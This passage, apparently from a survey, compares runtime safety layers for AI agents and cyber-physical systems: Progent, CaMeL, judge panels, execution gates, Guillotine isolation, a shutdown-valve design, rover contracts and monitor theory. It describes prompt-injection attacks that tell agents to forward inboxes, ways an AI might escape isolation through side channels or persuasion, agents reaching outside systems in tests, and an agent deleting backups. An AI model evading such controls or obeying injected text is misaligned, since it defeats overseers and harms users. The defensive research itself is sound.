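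The checks take only a few milliseconds, so the main burden is writing the rules. Wang and colleagues wrote theirs from descriptions of the same kinds of risk that the tests contained. The results are therefore good evidence that rules can express these hazards, but they don't show much about how well rules would handle hazards nobody has listed.

A language model, OpenAI's o1, also wrote rules from examples. Its rules stopped 87% of the risky code and five of the eight traffic violations. For the robot, the paper reports 96% precision and 71% recall, which would normally mean that nearly everything the rules blocked was dangerous but that they missed almost three in ten hazards. One rule banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. Another let it heat a kettle full of wine. On the road, a model-written rule made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres,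 whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

### Progent: permissions for each tool

AgentSpec allows any tool call that its rules don't catch, whereas Progent, from a team led by researchers at Berkeley, blocks any call that its rules don't permit. Progent's approach follows the security principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access it needs for its current task.

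*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that a user has told to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy permits only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. A language model that manages the policy proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy model narrows the rule so that messages can go only to that name. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. No rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the agent's call and returns an error. The agent then posts the summary.

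An attacker could also try to fool the policy model. Progent therefore uses ordinary code to compare each proposed policy $P'$ with the current policy $P$. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that $P$ permits, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any other change could add a permission, so it needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink, whatever the policy model proposes.

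The main test was AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent cut it from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools that closely resembled legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

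In these tests, the approver accepted every expansion to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee about shrinking permissions did not apply. The low attack rates came from the policy model's good choices. A careful human reviewer reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero. Such review may be practical, since only 6% of policy changes needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which reviews an earlier version of Progent, warns that hostile text could lead the policy model to loosen the rules. The approval step guards against this only if the approver sometimes refuses.

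Progent also helped models that already resisted attacks fairly well. It cut the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%. This supports combining a model's trained resistance to attacks with an outer safety layer.

Some attacks need no extra permission. If a user asks for a hotel booking, an attacker can try to make the agent prefer one valid hotel over another, using only the booking tool the agent is already allowed to call. Shi and colleagues left two attacks of this kind out of their tests. Progent also does not check what the agent tells the user. When it runs as a separate program between the agent and its tools, it cannot control tools built into the agent. For a team of agents working for one user, Shi and colleagues put a single layer around the whole team. Separate limits for each agent would raise the question of contracts between them, which the next section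 covers.

### CaMeL: separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks where each argument came from. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), it divides the work between two language models and a conventional program called an interpreter:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a complete plan as a short program. It never reads emails, web pages or other untrusted text.
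2. The interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, a quarantined model with no access to tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

Suppose the user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is in a chat channel. The plan is to read the channel, extract the address and send the message. An injected instruction in the channel cannot add a step, because the model that writes the plan never reads the channel. But it could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. A policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the message, because the label shows the address came from untrusted text.

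The same policy also blocks the message when the address is correct, because the label records where a value came from but not whether it is true. CaMeL therefore fails many ordinary tasks that depend on facts in emails and web pages. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In the same comparison, Progent completed 59 tasks and let at least 20 attacks through.

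Nikolaou and colleagues ran the same 97 tasks with a different model and no attacks, and CaMeL completed 49. In 22 of the failures the plan was wrong, and the policies blocked most of the others. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 task runs with its policies on, about half as many as another system that tracks data flow. These figures vary with the model and with how the testers adapted the system, but all three show a large loss in completed tasks.

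| System | Test | Attacks or hazards | Ordinary tasks completed | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Household robot | Up to 79% of instructions carried out, reduced to 0% | 58.6% before, 54.3% after | People, or a model whose rules people review |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% succeeded before, 1.0% after | About the same, according to Shi and colleagues | A model, with approval for new permissions |
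| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 0 of 629 succeeded | 29 of 97 (*SecureClaw*) or 49 of 97 (Nikolaou and colleagues) | Developers |

CaMeL checks each call when the plan reaches it, so an agent may do a great deal of work before a forbidden step stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before it starts. One of its rules for payments is

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big),$$

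where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path through the plan" and "tainted" means that a value may come from an untrusted source. If the check fails, the privileged model receives an example of the violation and tries to repair the plan.

Because CaMeLoT has the finished plan, it can also check that something eventually happens, such as an agent closing every security ticket it opens. The water-tank shield could not enforce a rule like that because it monitored a process with no end. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent. CaMeLoT rejected all seven and a simplified CaMeL rejected one, but the researchers had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL cannot express them. Some checks still have to wait until the plan runs, because the facts they depend on, such as who can read a shared file, may change in the meantime.

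### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

A low rate of successful attacks means little by itself, because an agent that did nothing would have a rate of zero. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a simple filter that removes whole tools from the agent. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 25% of its tasks, compared with 87% without a defence. The paper's own defence let through 0.5% of attacks, and the agent completed 80% of its tasks.

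Much of a good score can also come from the model's own resistance to attacks. Without any defence, 4.3% of attacks succeeded in that test, which used banking tasks and a DeepSeek model, compared with 39.9% in Progent's test, which used GPT-4o and a wider set of tasks.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) isolates the outer layer's effect by inserting the harmful tool call directly, as if the attacker had complete control of the model. Some of these attacks fail because they depend on earlier steps that never happened. Any others that fail were blocked by the outer layer. This is the right test for a layer that is supposed to work whatever the inner component does.

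Most of these benchmarks also use fairly predictable tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses open-ended tasks that require the agent to adapt as it works. GPT-4o completed far fewer of these tasks with each defence tested than it did without a defence. Rules are evidently harder to write for such tasks than for a bank transfer, because nobody can tell in advance which tools the agent will need.

### A second model as judge

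Fixed rules can also miss harm that depends on context. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must free disk space on a database. It finds a folder called "backups/active", takes "active" to mean backups still in progress, and deletes the only copies that could be used to restore the data. The command is valid and the agent has permission to delete files. Someone could write a rule to protect that folder, but only if they had thought of the danger first. A second language model that reads the command and the agent's reasons might notice the mistake without a specific rule.

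Such a judge can be wrong, and an attacker can aim injected instructions at the judge as well as the agent. *CT0* (2026) compared several guards on AgentDojo. Without a guard, 16 of 64 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks. One model used as a guard cut successful attacks to 4 but also cut completed tasks to 13. With another model as the guard, only 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. A fixed rule that looked for patterns in the text stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without a guard. The test used just two fixed attacks, which favours a rule that matches fixed patterns.

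He and Yu propose a panel of judges, built on different models and given different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. The judges can read information about the system but can't change anything. They sign their votes, and a conventional program carries out a proposed action only if the votes meet a threshold that rises with the possible damage. In a test on 500 simulated changes to cloud systems, a single judge approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%. The panel typically added 1.5 to 4 seconds of delay.

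This is a large improvement, but He and Yu tested their own prototype, and the safety figures exclude ambiguous cases, where judgement matters most. Judges trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes, a problem that a later section examines.

Fixed rules and judges work best together if the judge can only add refusals. In the shop, a judge could look at a photograph of the lamp and decide whether the customer deserved the refund. If an attacker fooled the judge every time, the fixed rules would still cap the shop's loss at 400,000 dollars.

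### Gates at the moment of execution

A correct decision can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. If two copies of the support agent request a refund for order 1001 at the same instant, and each check finds no earlier refund, both payments go through, breaking the rule of one refund per order. The cap on the shop's losses holds only if the gateway checks for an earlier refund and records the new one in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

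*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026), written mostly by employees of a Chinese security company, specifies a gate that checks an action before an agent carries it out. The action must be fully specified, including details such as the amount and the recipient. The gate checks it against a root policy and an operational policy, which may add requirements but may not weaken the root policy. It also requires evidence for each condition and refuses the action if any evidence is missing, expired or conflicting. If everything passes, the system can issue a permit for that action alone. The permit works once, and the gate checks it again at the moment of use, so a change to the account number would invalidate it.

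In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same permit at the same time, and exactly one succeeded. The software was a minimal example for financial transfers, so the result shows that the design can work but not that it is ready for use in a bank. Wu and colleagues also state that the gate cannot verify that the evidence is true or that every route to the money passes through it.

*Kairos* (2026) enforces its rules at the boundary between the agent and the rest of the system. On AgentDojo, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On *AgentDyn*'s open-ended tasks, it cut that share from 37.8% to 1.7%, again with little loss in task completion when there was no attack. During attacks, though, the agent completed only 37% of its tasks with the defence, compared with 56% without it. An attacker who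 cannot steal anything may therefore still be able to stop the agent from working.

Industrial plants need similar checks before an action takes effect. In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor and still recommend something dangerous. Their framework tests a proposed action against several conditions, including the quality of the evidence, the model's authority and the predicted physical effects, and rejects the action if it fails any one of them. The right answer can be to wait, check or call a person. The framework only evaluates recommendations offline, but a gate in a running plant could apply the same principle.

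### Isolation and physical fail-safes

All of these checks depend on isolation. In 2026, several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems through faulty isolation.

Guillotine is a proposal for much stronger isolation of AI that could threaten humanity by accident or malice. *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces its summary. The AI would run under a hypervisor, like the program that kept the neural network away from the rover's motors. Because a powerful AI might study the hypervisor or the hardware beneath it to find a way of taking control, Guillotine's designers want to develop the hypervisor together with the processors, memory, storage and network hardware. This is partly to stop the AI from learning anything from side channels, which are unintended clues such as how long an operation takes.

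If that isolation failed, physical fail-safes would take over. Electromechanical switches could disconnect the network cables, or operators could flood the data centre. Like the wedges in the lift, these measures have to act in time, because cutting a cable does not bring back anything already sent out. Flooding a data centre is also so expensive that operators might hesitate if the evidence was unclear. Schneier notes that many proposed AI safety policies have no robust technical means of making an AI comply.

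### A shutdown button between two sandboxes

Physical fail-safes are built in case an AI resists being turned off. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) instead explores giving an AI the main goal of shutting itself down and the secondary goal of helping people. The AI would do useful work while it was too weak to shut itself down, and would switch itself off if it became dangerously capable.

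The design puts one sandbox inside another. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability would be enough to break out of it. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, and a simple, reliable shutdown button sits between the two. For example, the designers could tell the AI about a public website that shuts it down after a single visit. If the AI gained unrestricted web access, visiting that site would be the quickest way to reach its main goal. To detect an ability to manipulate people, the designers could set puzzles about what others are thinking, make them easier than manipulating someone, and have the inner sandbox open when the AI solves them.

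Unlike the other layers in this section, this one depends on the inner component's goal. A conventional tripwire can fail if an AI hides its abilities, whereas an AI whose goal was to be shut down would have a reason to set it off. But if training produced a slightly different goal, the AI might ignore the button. It might also delay shutdown to finish its second task first, or shut itself down destructively. The designers would also need to anticipate every dangerous ability, because one that did not open the inner sandbox would leave the AI running. The outer sandbox would remain, but the AI must communicate with people to be useful, and it could try to persuade them to let it out.

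Conitzer also worries that after a shutdown, people might simply strengthen the inner sandbox and turn the AI back on, which would defeat the purpose of the design. If the AI had worked well for years, people might depend on it so heavily that the shutdown itself would do serious harm.

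## A rover with nested layers: when limits on parts protect the whole

Most of the systems described so far have one unverified component with one or more layers around it. If a machine has several unverified components, each can have its own layer, but the layers may depend on one another. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) worked out how to combine such layers on a small wheeled rover. The rover has to visit a list of targets without hitting anything or running out of power.

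The rover's control system has three parts. Mission planning chooses the next target, navigation steers towards it around obstacles, and a low-level controller turns the wheels and reads the sensors. In the simulation, mission planning makes a decision every 0.2 seconds, navigation every 0.1 seconds and the low-level controller every 0.05 seconds.

The rover has no map and can detect a power station only from within 10 centimetres, so when its battery runs low, it returns to the last station it passed. It retraces its own path because obstacles might block any other route.

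### One large layer or several separate ones

Engineers could put a single safety layer around the whole rover. Each part can run on either its normal controller or its fallback, so a system with $n$ parts has $2^n$ possible combinations. To choose safely among them, the engineers would have to calculate the states from which each combination could keep the rover safe. Ten parts would need 1,024 calculations, each covering the whole rover, and changing one part's fallback would require repeating half of them.

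Giving each part an independent layer is much simpler, but it does not account for how the parts interact. A layer around navigation can prevent collisions, and a layer around mission planning can turn the rover back when the battery is low. But the battery level at which the rover must turn back depends on how much energy navigation will use on the way home, which the mission-planning layer does not control.

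### Contracts and the rule that joins them

Phan and colleagues solve this by giving each part a contract, which lists the part's inputs and outputs, what it assumes about them and what it guarantees in return. They then join the contracts with a proof rule:

$$\frac{\langle p \rangle\, M_1\, \langle q \rangle \qquad \langle \text{true} \rangle\, M_2\, \langle p \rangle}{\langle \text{true} \rangle\, (M_1 \parallel M_2)\, \langle q \rangle}$$

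$\langle p \rangle\, M_1\, \langle q \rangle$ means that part $M_1$ guarantees $q$ whenever $p$ holds, and "true" means that a part needs no assumption. If both statements above the line are correct, so is the one below it. So if part 1 guarantees $q$ whenever $p$ holds, and part 2 always guarantees $p$, the two together always guarantee $q$.

On the rover, $M_1$ is mission planning and $q$ is the requirement that the battery always holds enough energy to get back to the last station. $M_2$ is navigation together with the wheels and the rover itself, and $p$ is a limit on how much energy the return journey can use. Each guarantee covers a single period between decisions. The rover starts at a station, where $q$ is true, and the contracts ensure that if $q$ is true at the start of a period, it is still true at the end. So $q$ stays true for the whole journey.

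In this rule, only one part's contract includes an assumption about the other part. Suppose instead that navigation guaranteed a low-energy return only if mission planning turned back in time, while mission planning guaranteed to turn back in time only if the return was low-energy. Both could then fail together without either breaking its contract. Rules exist for parts that rely on each other, but they need extra conditions to rule out such circular reasoning.

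The contracts also let engineers work on one part at a time. To verify mission planning, they need to know only the limit on the return energy. They can also replace navigation with a completely different program, as long as the new program guarantees the same limit.

### When to turn back

Suppose the rover leaves a station with 100 units of energy and uses at most 2 units per period. Navigation's fallback guarantees that returning costs no more than the rover has spent on the way out. If the rover has spent $s$ units and drives on for another period, it could have as little as $100 - (s + 2)$ units left, and could need $s + 2$ of them to get back. It can safely continue only if

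$$100 - (s + 2) \ge s + 2, \quad \text{which means} \quad s \le 48.$$

A rover that has spent 48 units can drive for one more period, turn back at 50 and reach the station with an empty battery. Phan and colleagues' rule is slightly stricter because it requires some energy to be left over, so their rover would turn back at 48. Their rule also counts the energy needed to turn around, about 1.5 units in the simulation, which this example leaves out.

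The electric van that drove too far from its depot needed a limit like this one.

In the simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units left and reached the station with 0.07. It could wait until it had well below 50 units because it had passed another station, without recharging there, and so had a shorter journey back. The remainder shows the limit was not overcautious, though a real rover would need a larger margin for errors in its sensors and motors.

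### Why both layers must switch together

The calculation is valid only if navigation uses its fallback on the way home. Suppose mission planning turns the rover back when it has 50 units left, but navigation keeps using its normal, unverified controller, which takes a route that uses 20% more. The rover needs 60 units but has only 50, so it stops about five-sixths of the way back.

Neither part looks faulty by itself. Mission planning turned the rover back at the right time, given its assumption about the return journey. Navigation avoided every obstacle and headed for the destination it was given, so a layer that checked only for collisions would not have intervened.

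Phan and colleagues prevent this with coordinated switching. A direct signal links the two decision modules, so when mission planning switches to its fallback, navigation has to switch too. Navigation's contract limits the return energy only while mission planning's fallback is active. On the way to a target, navigation's normal controller can therefore take any route that avoids obstacles. Once the rover turns back, the limit applies, and only navigation's fallback can guarantee it.

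The engineers could avoid the joint switch if they could prove that the normal controller never uses more than 20% extra energy on the way back, but they cannot prove such a limit for an unverified controller. With that limit, mission planning would require $100 - (s + 2) \ge 1.2(s + 2)$, so the rover would have to turn back after spending about 43 units instead of 48.

Navigation's fallback stays within its energy limit by following the rover's recorded positions in reverse. Phan and colleagues considered three ways to do this. Replaying the motor commands backwards would work on a perfect machine, but on a real one small errors would accumulate. Driving in a straight line from each recorded point to the next would correct those errors but use more energy, and the rover could hit an obstacle by cutting a corner. They chose to calculate the speed and turn that best fit each stretch of the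 original curve, which keeps the errors small without changing the route much.

Navigation also has two layers, one inside the other. The inner layer surrounds the program that steers towards targets, and stops the rover if it is about to hit something. The outer layer uses that program and the inner layer together as its normal controller, and switches to the fallback when the rover has to go back. The fallback also avoids collisions, because it retraces a path the rover has already driven and the obstacles do not move.

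These guarantees depend on the assumptions in the contracts. If someone left a box on the path after the rover had passed, the rover might hit it on the way back. The proof also assumes that energy use depends only on how fast the wheels turn, which would be false on a hill. A rover that had used 30 units of energy driving down a slope might need 60 to climb back up.

The same method can cover a rule about finishing on time. Phan and colleagues outline a proof for a rover that must visit all its targets before a deadline. Navigation's fallback guarantees a maximum travel time between any two points, and mission planning switches to its own fallback while there is still time to reach the remaining targets. The rover needs a map, because it cannot guarantee a travel time through unknown obstacles. Without the deadline, this would be one of the rules the water-tank shield could not enforce.

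### NASA's architecture: when monitors disagree

Phan and colleagues designed the rover's contracts so that its layers never require opposite actions. An aircraft may face several hazards at once, and avoiding one can mean flying into another. NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) handles this with a separate monitor for each hazard and a priority rule to choose between them.

Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, prefer several simple monitors to a single "mother of all" monitor because they are more robust and easier to verify. One monitor watches for terrain, another for other aircraft and another for the edges of permitted airspace. Each can request a manoeuvre and report the consequence of the hazard. A central function called the Moral Compass then gives control to the monitor reporting the most serious consequence. According to NASA's *Resilient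 Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, protecting people comes first, then protecting property, then completing the mission.

For example, a drone might be flying close to a hillside when a piloted aeroplane descends towards it. The air-collision monitor requests a dive and the terrain monitor requests a climb. In *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, Skoog classes an air collision as a loss of life and a ground collision as a loss of property, so the drone dives, even if that means hitting the hill.

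This settles which monitor should prevail, but the choice can be wrong if the rule doesn't fit the situation. If there were houses on the hillside, the crash could kill people too, and a rule that always treated the ground as property would lead to the wrong choice. A sharp turn might avoid both the aeroplane and the hill. In Skoog's diagram for a later version of EVAA, monitors report which manoeuvres are not viable, which could help the system find such a turn.

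Hook and Skoog also add a second switch for when the system's integrity degrades, for instance because its sensor readings have become inconsistent. This switch is meant to keep the safety monitors working in an emergency, which is safer than switching the outer layer off.

EVAA's published tests show that the priority rule can work, but not how often it fails. Skoog reports that flight tests of an early version began in May 2017, after simulator tests. They included a conflict between following a route, staying out of a no-fly zone and avoiding a 600-foot obstacle. The slides list resolving this conflict as an accomplishment but don't give the number of flights or a failure rate.

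NASA later planned to test a more advanced version on the HQ-90, a 120-pound drone that takes off vertically. When the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted flying, the team connected EVAA's flight hardware to a home flight simulator. A developer flew with a joystick, and EVAA took over when it detected a hazard. The HQ-90 flights had not yet happened when NASA described the project.

### Dividing AI into bounded services

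Whether a similar approach could work for advanced AI depends partly on whether people build it in separate parts. Eric Drexler, whose ideas also underlie the Open Agency Architecture, has proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent. Each would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited resources and a definite end. People could combine services to do almost anything, including developing new services, without building one system that pursued long-term goals of its own.

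A contract is easier to write for a bounded task. Suppose a company uses one service to read invoices and another to pay them. The payment service guarantees never to pay an invoice twice, as long as the reading service always gives the same invoice the same number. If the reading service can guarantee this, the proof rule applies to the two services together.

A language model cannot guarantee that a company won't pay the same invoice twice. If a supplier sends a reminder for invoice 1081 and the model reads the number as 1031, the company might pay again. As on the rover, the guarantee has to come from something simpler, such as a barcode that an ordinary program can read and check.

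Bounded services are also less convenient than one general agent. A company may prefer an agent that can read an invoice, question the supplier about an odd charge and then decide whether to pay, because the agent can handle problems that nobody has assigned to a particular service. Companies are therefore likely to feel the most pressure to use general agents where contracts are hardest to write.

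### A contract framework for language-model agents

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply contracts to language-model agents differently, by dividing the safety checks instead of the agent. Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if they need it and leave them alone during rest periods. A language model writes the plan, and three layers check it at different times.

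| Layer | When it checks | Example | Assumed chance that its guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | Rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours | 95% |
| Operational | Once sensors have shown the surroundings | Blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way | 90% |
| Functional | While the robot moves | Limits the force of its arm as it hands over water | 92% |

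Each layer assumes what the previous layer guarantees. For example, the operational layer guarantees that the robot is in conditions engineers have certified it for, such as a corridor with enough light for its speed. The functional layer relies on this to guarantee that the robot will not hit anyone. Information also flows the other way. If someone has moved the furniture in Room 18, the functional layer can report the problem and the system can make a new plan.

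Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check could replace the three. A check before the robot starts cannot show what is happening in Room 15, and one in the corridor cannot show whether someone will step in front of the robot a minute later. This is a strong argument for checking at several stages, but a weaker one for needing exactly three layers. If a single program made all three checks at the right times, Bensalem and colleagues would say that it contained the three layers implicitly. They prefer explicit boundaries so that engineers can test each layer separately.

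The guarantees are probabilities, since a language model may produce a different plan each time it receives the same instruction. Suppose the robot carries out 100 tasks. With the percentages in the table, the user layer's guarantee fails on 5 of them, the operational layer's on 10 and the functional layer's on 8. In the worst case, these are all different tasks, and 77 remain safe:

$$P(\text{safe}) \ge p_U + p_O + p_F - 2 = 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 - 2 = 0.77.$$

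This minimum holds whether or not the failures are related. To get an exact figure, engineers would need to know how well each layer performs on the plans that have passed the earlier ones:

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U \times p_{O|U} \times p_{F|OU}.$$

Here $p_{O|U}$ is the chance that the operational guarantee holds when the user guarantee does, and $p_{F|OU}$ is the chance that the functional guarantee holds when both others do. If the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, these chances might rise to 94% and 96%, giving $0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 \approx 0.857$.

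One of the paper's other formulas wrongly gives 83% as a minimum. It adds the rates at which each pair of layers fails together to the 77% minimum, but this counts tasks as safe when all three layers fail. With the same inputs, the paper's exact calculation gives a lower figure, 82.6%. The paper's illustrative inputs are also inconsistent, so 82.6% differs from 85.7% even though both should describe the same probability.

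All these percentages are illustrations, since Bensalem and colleagues did no experiments. Even the best of them would be far too low for most uses. At 85.7%, a robot that carried out ten tasks a day would break a guarantee on one or two of them. Strengthening one layer cannot make up for a weak one, because each checks something different. If poor sensors cut the operational layer's figure to 75%, the minimum would fall to 62%, and raising the other two layers to 99% would raise it only to 73%.

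Bensalem and colleagues identify three main open problems:

- **Measuring the probabilities.** Standard statistical methods assume that observations are independent, but each step an agent takes depends on the earlier ones. If developers replace the language model, they also have to measure the probabilities again.
- **Handling small departures from the assumptions.** In a conventional contract, the guarantee lapses as soon as an assumption is false. Bensalem and colleagues would like it to weaken gradually instead. This requires a way to measure how far a plan is from an acceptable one, which is easy for a speed limit but unsolved for the meaning of a sentence.
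- **Covering several agents.** One agent can mislead another without giving any instruction that looks malicious. Bensalem and colleagues suggest a further layer that traces each instruction back to a person with the authority to give it.

The layers may also share a weakness if the same language model operates more than one of them, as a later section discusses.

### A model with no separate parts

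A contract needs a boundary between the parts it covers. On the rover, engineers can check the signal that passes from mission planning to navigation because these are separate programs. A general-purpose model has no such internal boundary. It may use many of the same internal numbers to plan a journey, recognise a pedestrian and write an email, and nobody has stated what conditions one group of those numbers must meet for the rest to work properly.

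Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, accept that formal verification of large models faces severe problems of scale and specification. They recommend putting contracts between the model and conventional software. For example, a model that recognises objects should output the label "pedestrian" together with the evidence for it, its uncertainty and the conditions in which it is reliable. When those conditions do not hold, the model should output "unknown". Developers who update the model may not need to verify the whole system again if the new version meets the same contract.

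Zheng and colleagues warn that contracts are not enough if information loses its meaning as it passes between parts. Suppose a model outputs a 40% chance of a pedestrian, and the next program converts every figure below 50% to "no pedestrian". The planner could then prove its route was clear, and the vehicle could still hit someone. Engineers therefore have to verify the conversion as well as the parts on either side of it.

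Developers can also create boundaries by controlling what each copy of a model can read and do. Ordinary software enforces CaMeL's separation of planning from reading untrusted text, so the separation would remain even if both models were copies of the same one. But the software controls only what passes between the copies. If a single model reads the email, makes the plan and carries it out, engineers can set limits only on its final actions.

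### Whether safety belongs to the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety is a property of a whole system, and that making each part reliable does not make the system safe. Accidents can happen even when every part works as specified, if the designers overlooked how the parts would interact. The conflict between Uber's and Volvo's radars in Tempe, for instance, did not mean that either was faulty.

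Leveson instead starts with the losses that people want to prevent. In her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, engineers map who or what controls each part of a system and what information comes back to the controller. They then look for ways a command could be dangerous, such as arriving too late or not at all. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) was the first study to apply this method to a neural-network controller with runtime assurance around it.

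The rover with uncoordinated layers supports Leveson's argument, because mission planning and navigation each do their own job and the rover still runs out of power. Contracts address this version of the problem well. The engineers start with the requirement that the rover never runs out of power and work out what each part has to guarantee. They can then prove that the two parts together meet the requirement.

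Contracts on the parts can protect the whole only if they cover the relevant interactions. Phan and colleagues point out that a contract cannot guarantee a system-wide property that depends on a variable the contract leaves out. Suppose a company has twenty payment services, and each guarantees to spend no more than 5,000 dollars a day. All twenty could keep to their contracts and still spend 100,000 dollars in a day, leaving the company unable to pay its staff. To prevent this, the company would have to add its bank balance to the contracts and make one part responsible for protecting it.

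Adding the balance is easy once somebody has thought of it. Leveson's kind of analysis can help engineers find such omissions, and contracts can then show whether the parts jointly meet the new requirement. Neither method can ensure that the engineers have thought of everything. Human behaviour is particularly hard to include. A contract could include the assumption that a safety driver will watch the road, but the driver in Tempe did not, and stating the assumption would not have changed that.

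## What a layer can guarantee without seeing inside the component

No layer that works only from outside can enforce certain rules, even if engineers state them perfectly and the layer never malfunctions. The computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out the limits for the simplest kind of layer, a monitor that observes a program's steps one at a time and can only halt the program before a forbidden step. Firewalls and the file access controls in operating systems work this way.

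### Rules that a halting monitor can enforce

A halting monitor has a record of what the program has done and of the step it is about to take. It has no information about later steps, or about what the program would have done with different inputs. Schneider shows that it can therefore enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

1. The rule judges each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
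2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will repair it.
3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a rule that meets all three a safety property. "Never send a message after reading the secret file" is an example. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read the file. It allows everything until the program reads the file, then halts the program at the first attempt to send a message.

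"Leak no information from the secret file" fails the first condition. Suppose an assistant reads a patient's file and then books an appointment for 3 pm. If it books every patient at 3 pm, the time reveals nothing. If it books cancer patients at 3 pm and everyone else at 4 pm, anyone who can read the calendar can tell who has cancer. In both cases, the monitor sees the assistant read the file and book 3 pm, so it cannot tell the leak from an ordinary booking.

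A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as no bookings after reading a file. Schneider notes that monitors said to control the flow of information all do something like this. The stricter rule also forbids harmless bookings, much as CaMeL's labels block a message to the right address because the address came from an untrusted source.

Rules that require something to happen fail the third condition, and the water-tank shield could not enforce them either. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can block every action by the shop except delivering the goods, but it cannot make the shop deliver.

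A deadline would let the monitor detect the failure at a definite moment, but the monitor could not prevent it. If nobody may wait longer than 60 seconds, time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program, just as an aircraft would keep falling.

Monitors that work by halting a program combine well. If one forbids sending after reading and another forbids deleting files, a program running under both must obey both rules, because stopping a program early can never break a safety property. This is the simplest mathematical support for nesting safety layers. It doesn't extend to layers that take other actions, because those actions can conflict. For example, a drone's terrain monitor and air-collision monitor can trigger opposite manoeuvres.

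### What a monitor gains by altering actions

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions, insert new ones, or both. They expect a good monitor to produce output that always obeys the rule and to preserve the meaning of runs that were already acceptable. Without the second requirement, a monitor could enforce any rule by ignoring the program and producing the same acceptable actions every time.

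These extra powers often don't let a monitor enforce any more rules. Suppose the program might attempt any sequence of actions, and the monitor must let through each action of an acceptable run before it considers the next. Ligatti and colleagues prove that a monitor of any of these kinds can then enforce the safety properties and no other rules. If a run violates a rule but might later satisfy it, the monitor has to alter the run immediately in case it never does, and can then no longer reproduce the original run exactly.

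A monitor that can alter a program's actions has an advantage over one that can only halt it when engineers know something about the program in advance. Suppose a program always reserves a printer, prints up to two copies and then releases the printer, and the office decides to allow only one copy. A monitor that can only halt the program would stop it at the second copy and leave the printer reserved. A monitor that can suppress actions would drop the second copy and let the program release the printer. However, engineers usually lack this knowledge about an unverified inner component.

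A layer can also guarantee more when small changes to the component's actions make no practical difference. In one of Ligatti and colleagues' examples, a passenger on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding. If someone boards without showing one, a monitor that can only halt has no good option, because the passenger may still show it. A monitor that can insert actions has the passenger show the ticket to the driver immediately. If the passenger would have shown it later, showing it twice does no harm.

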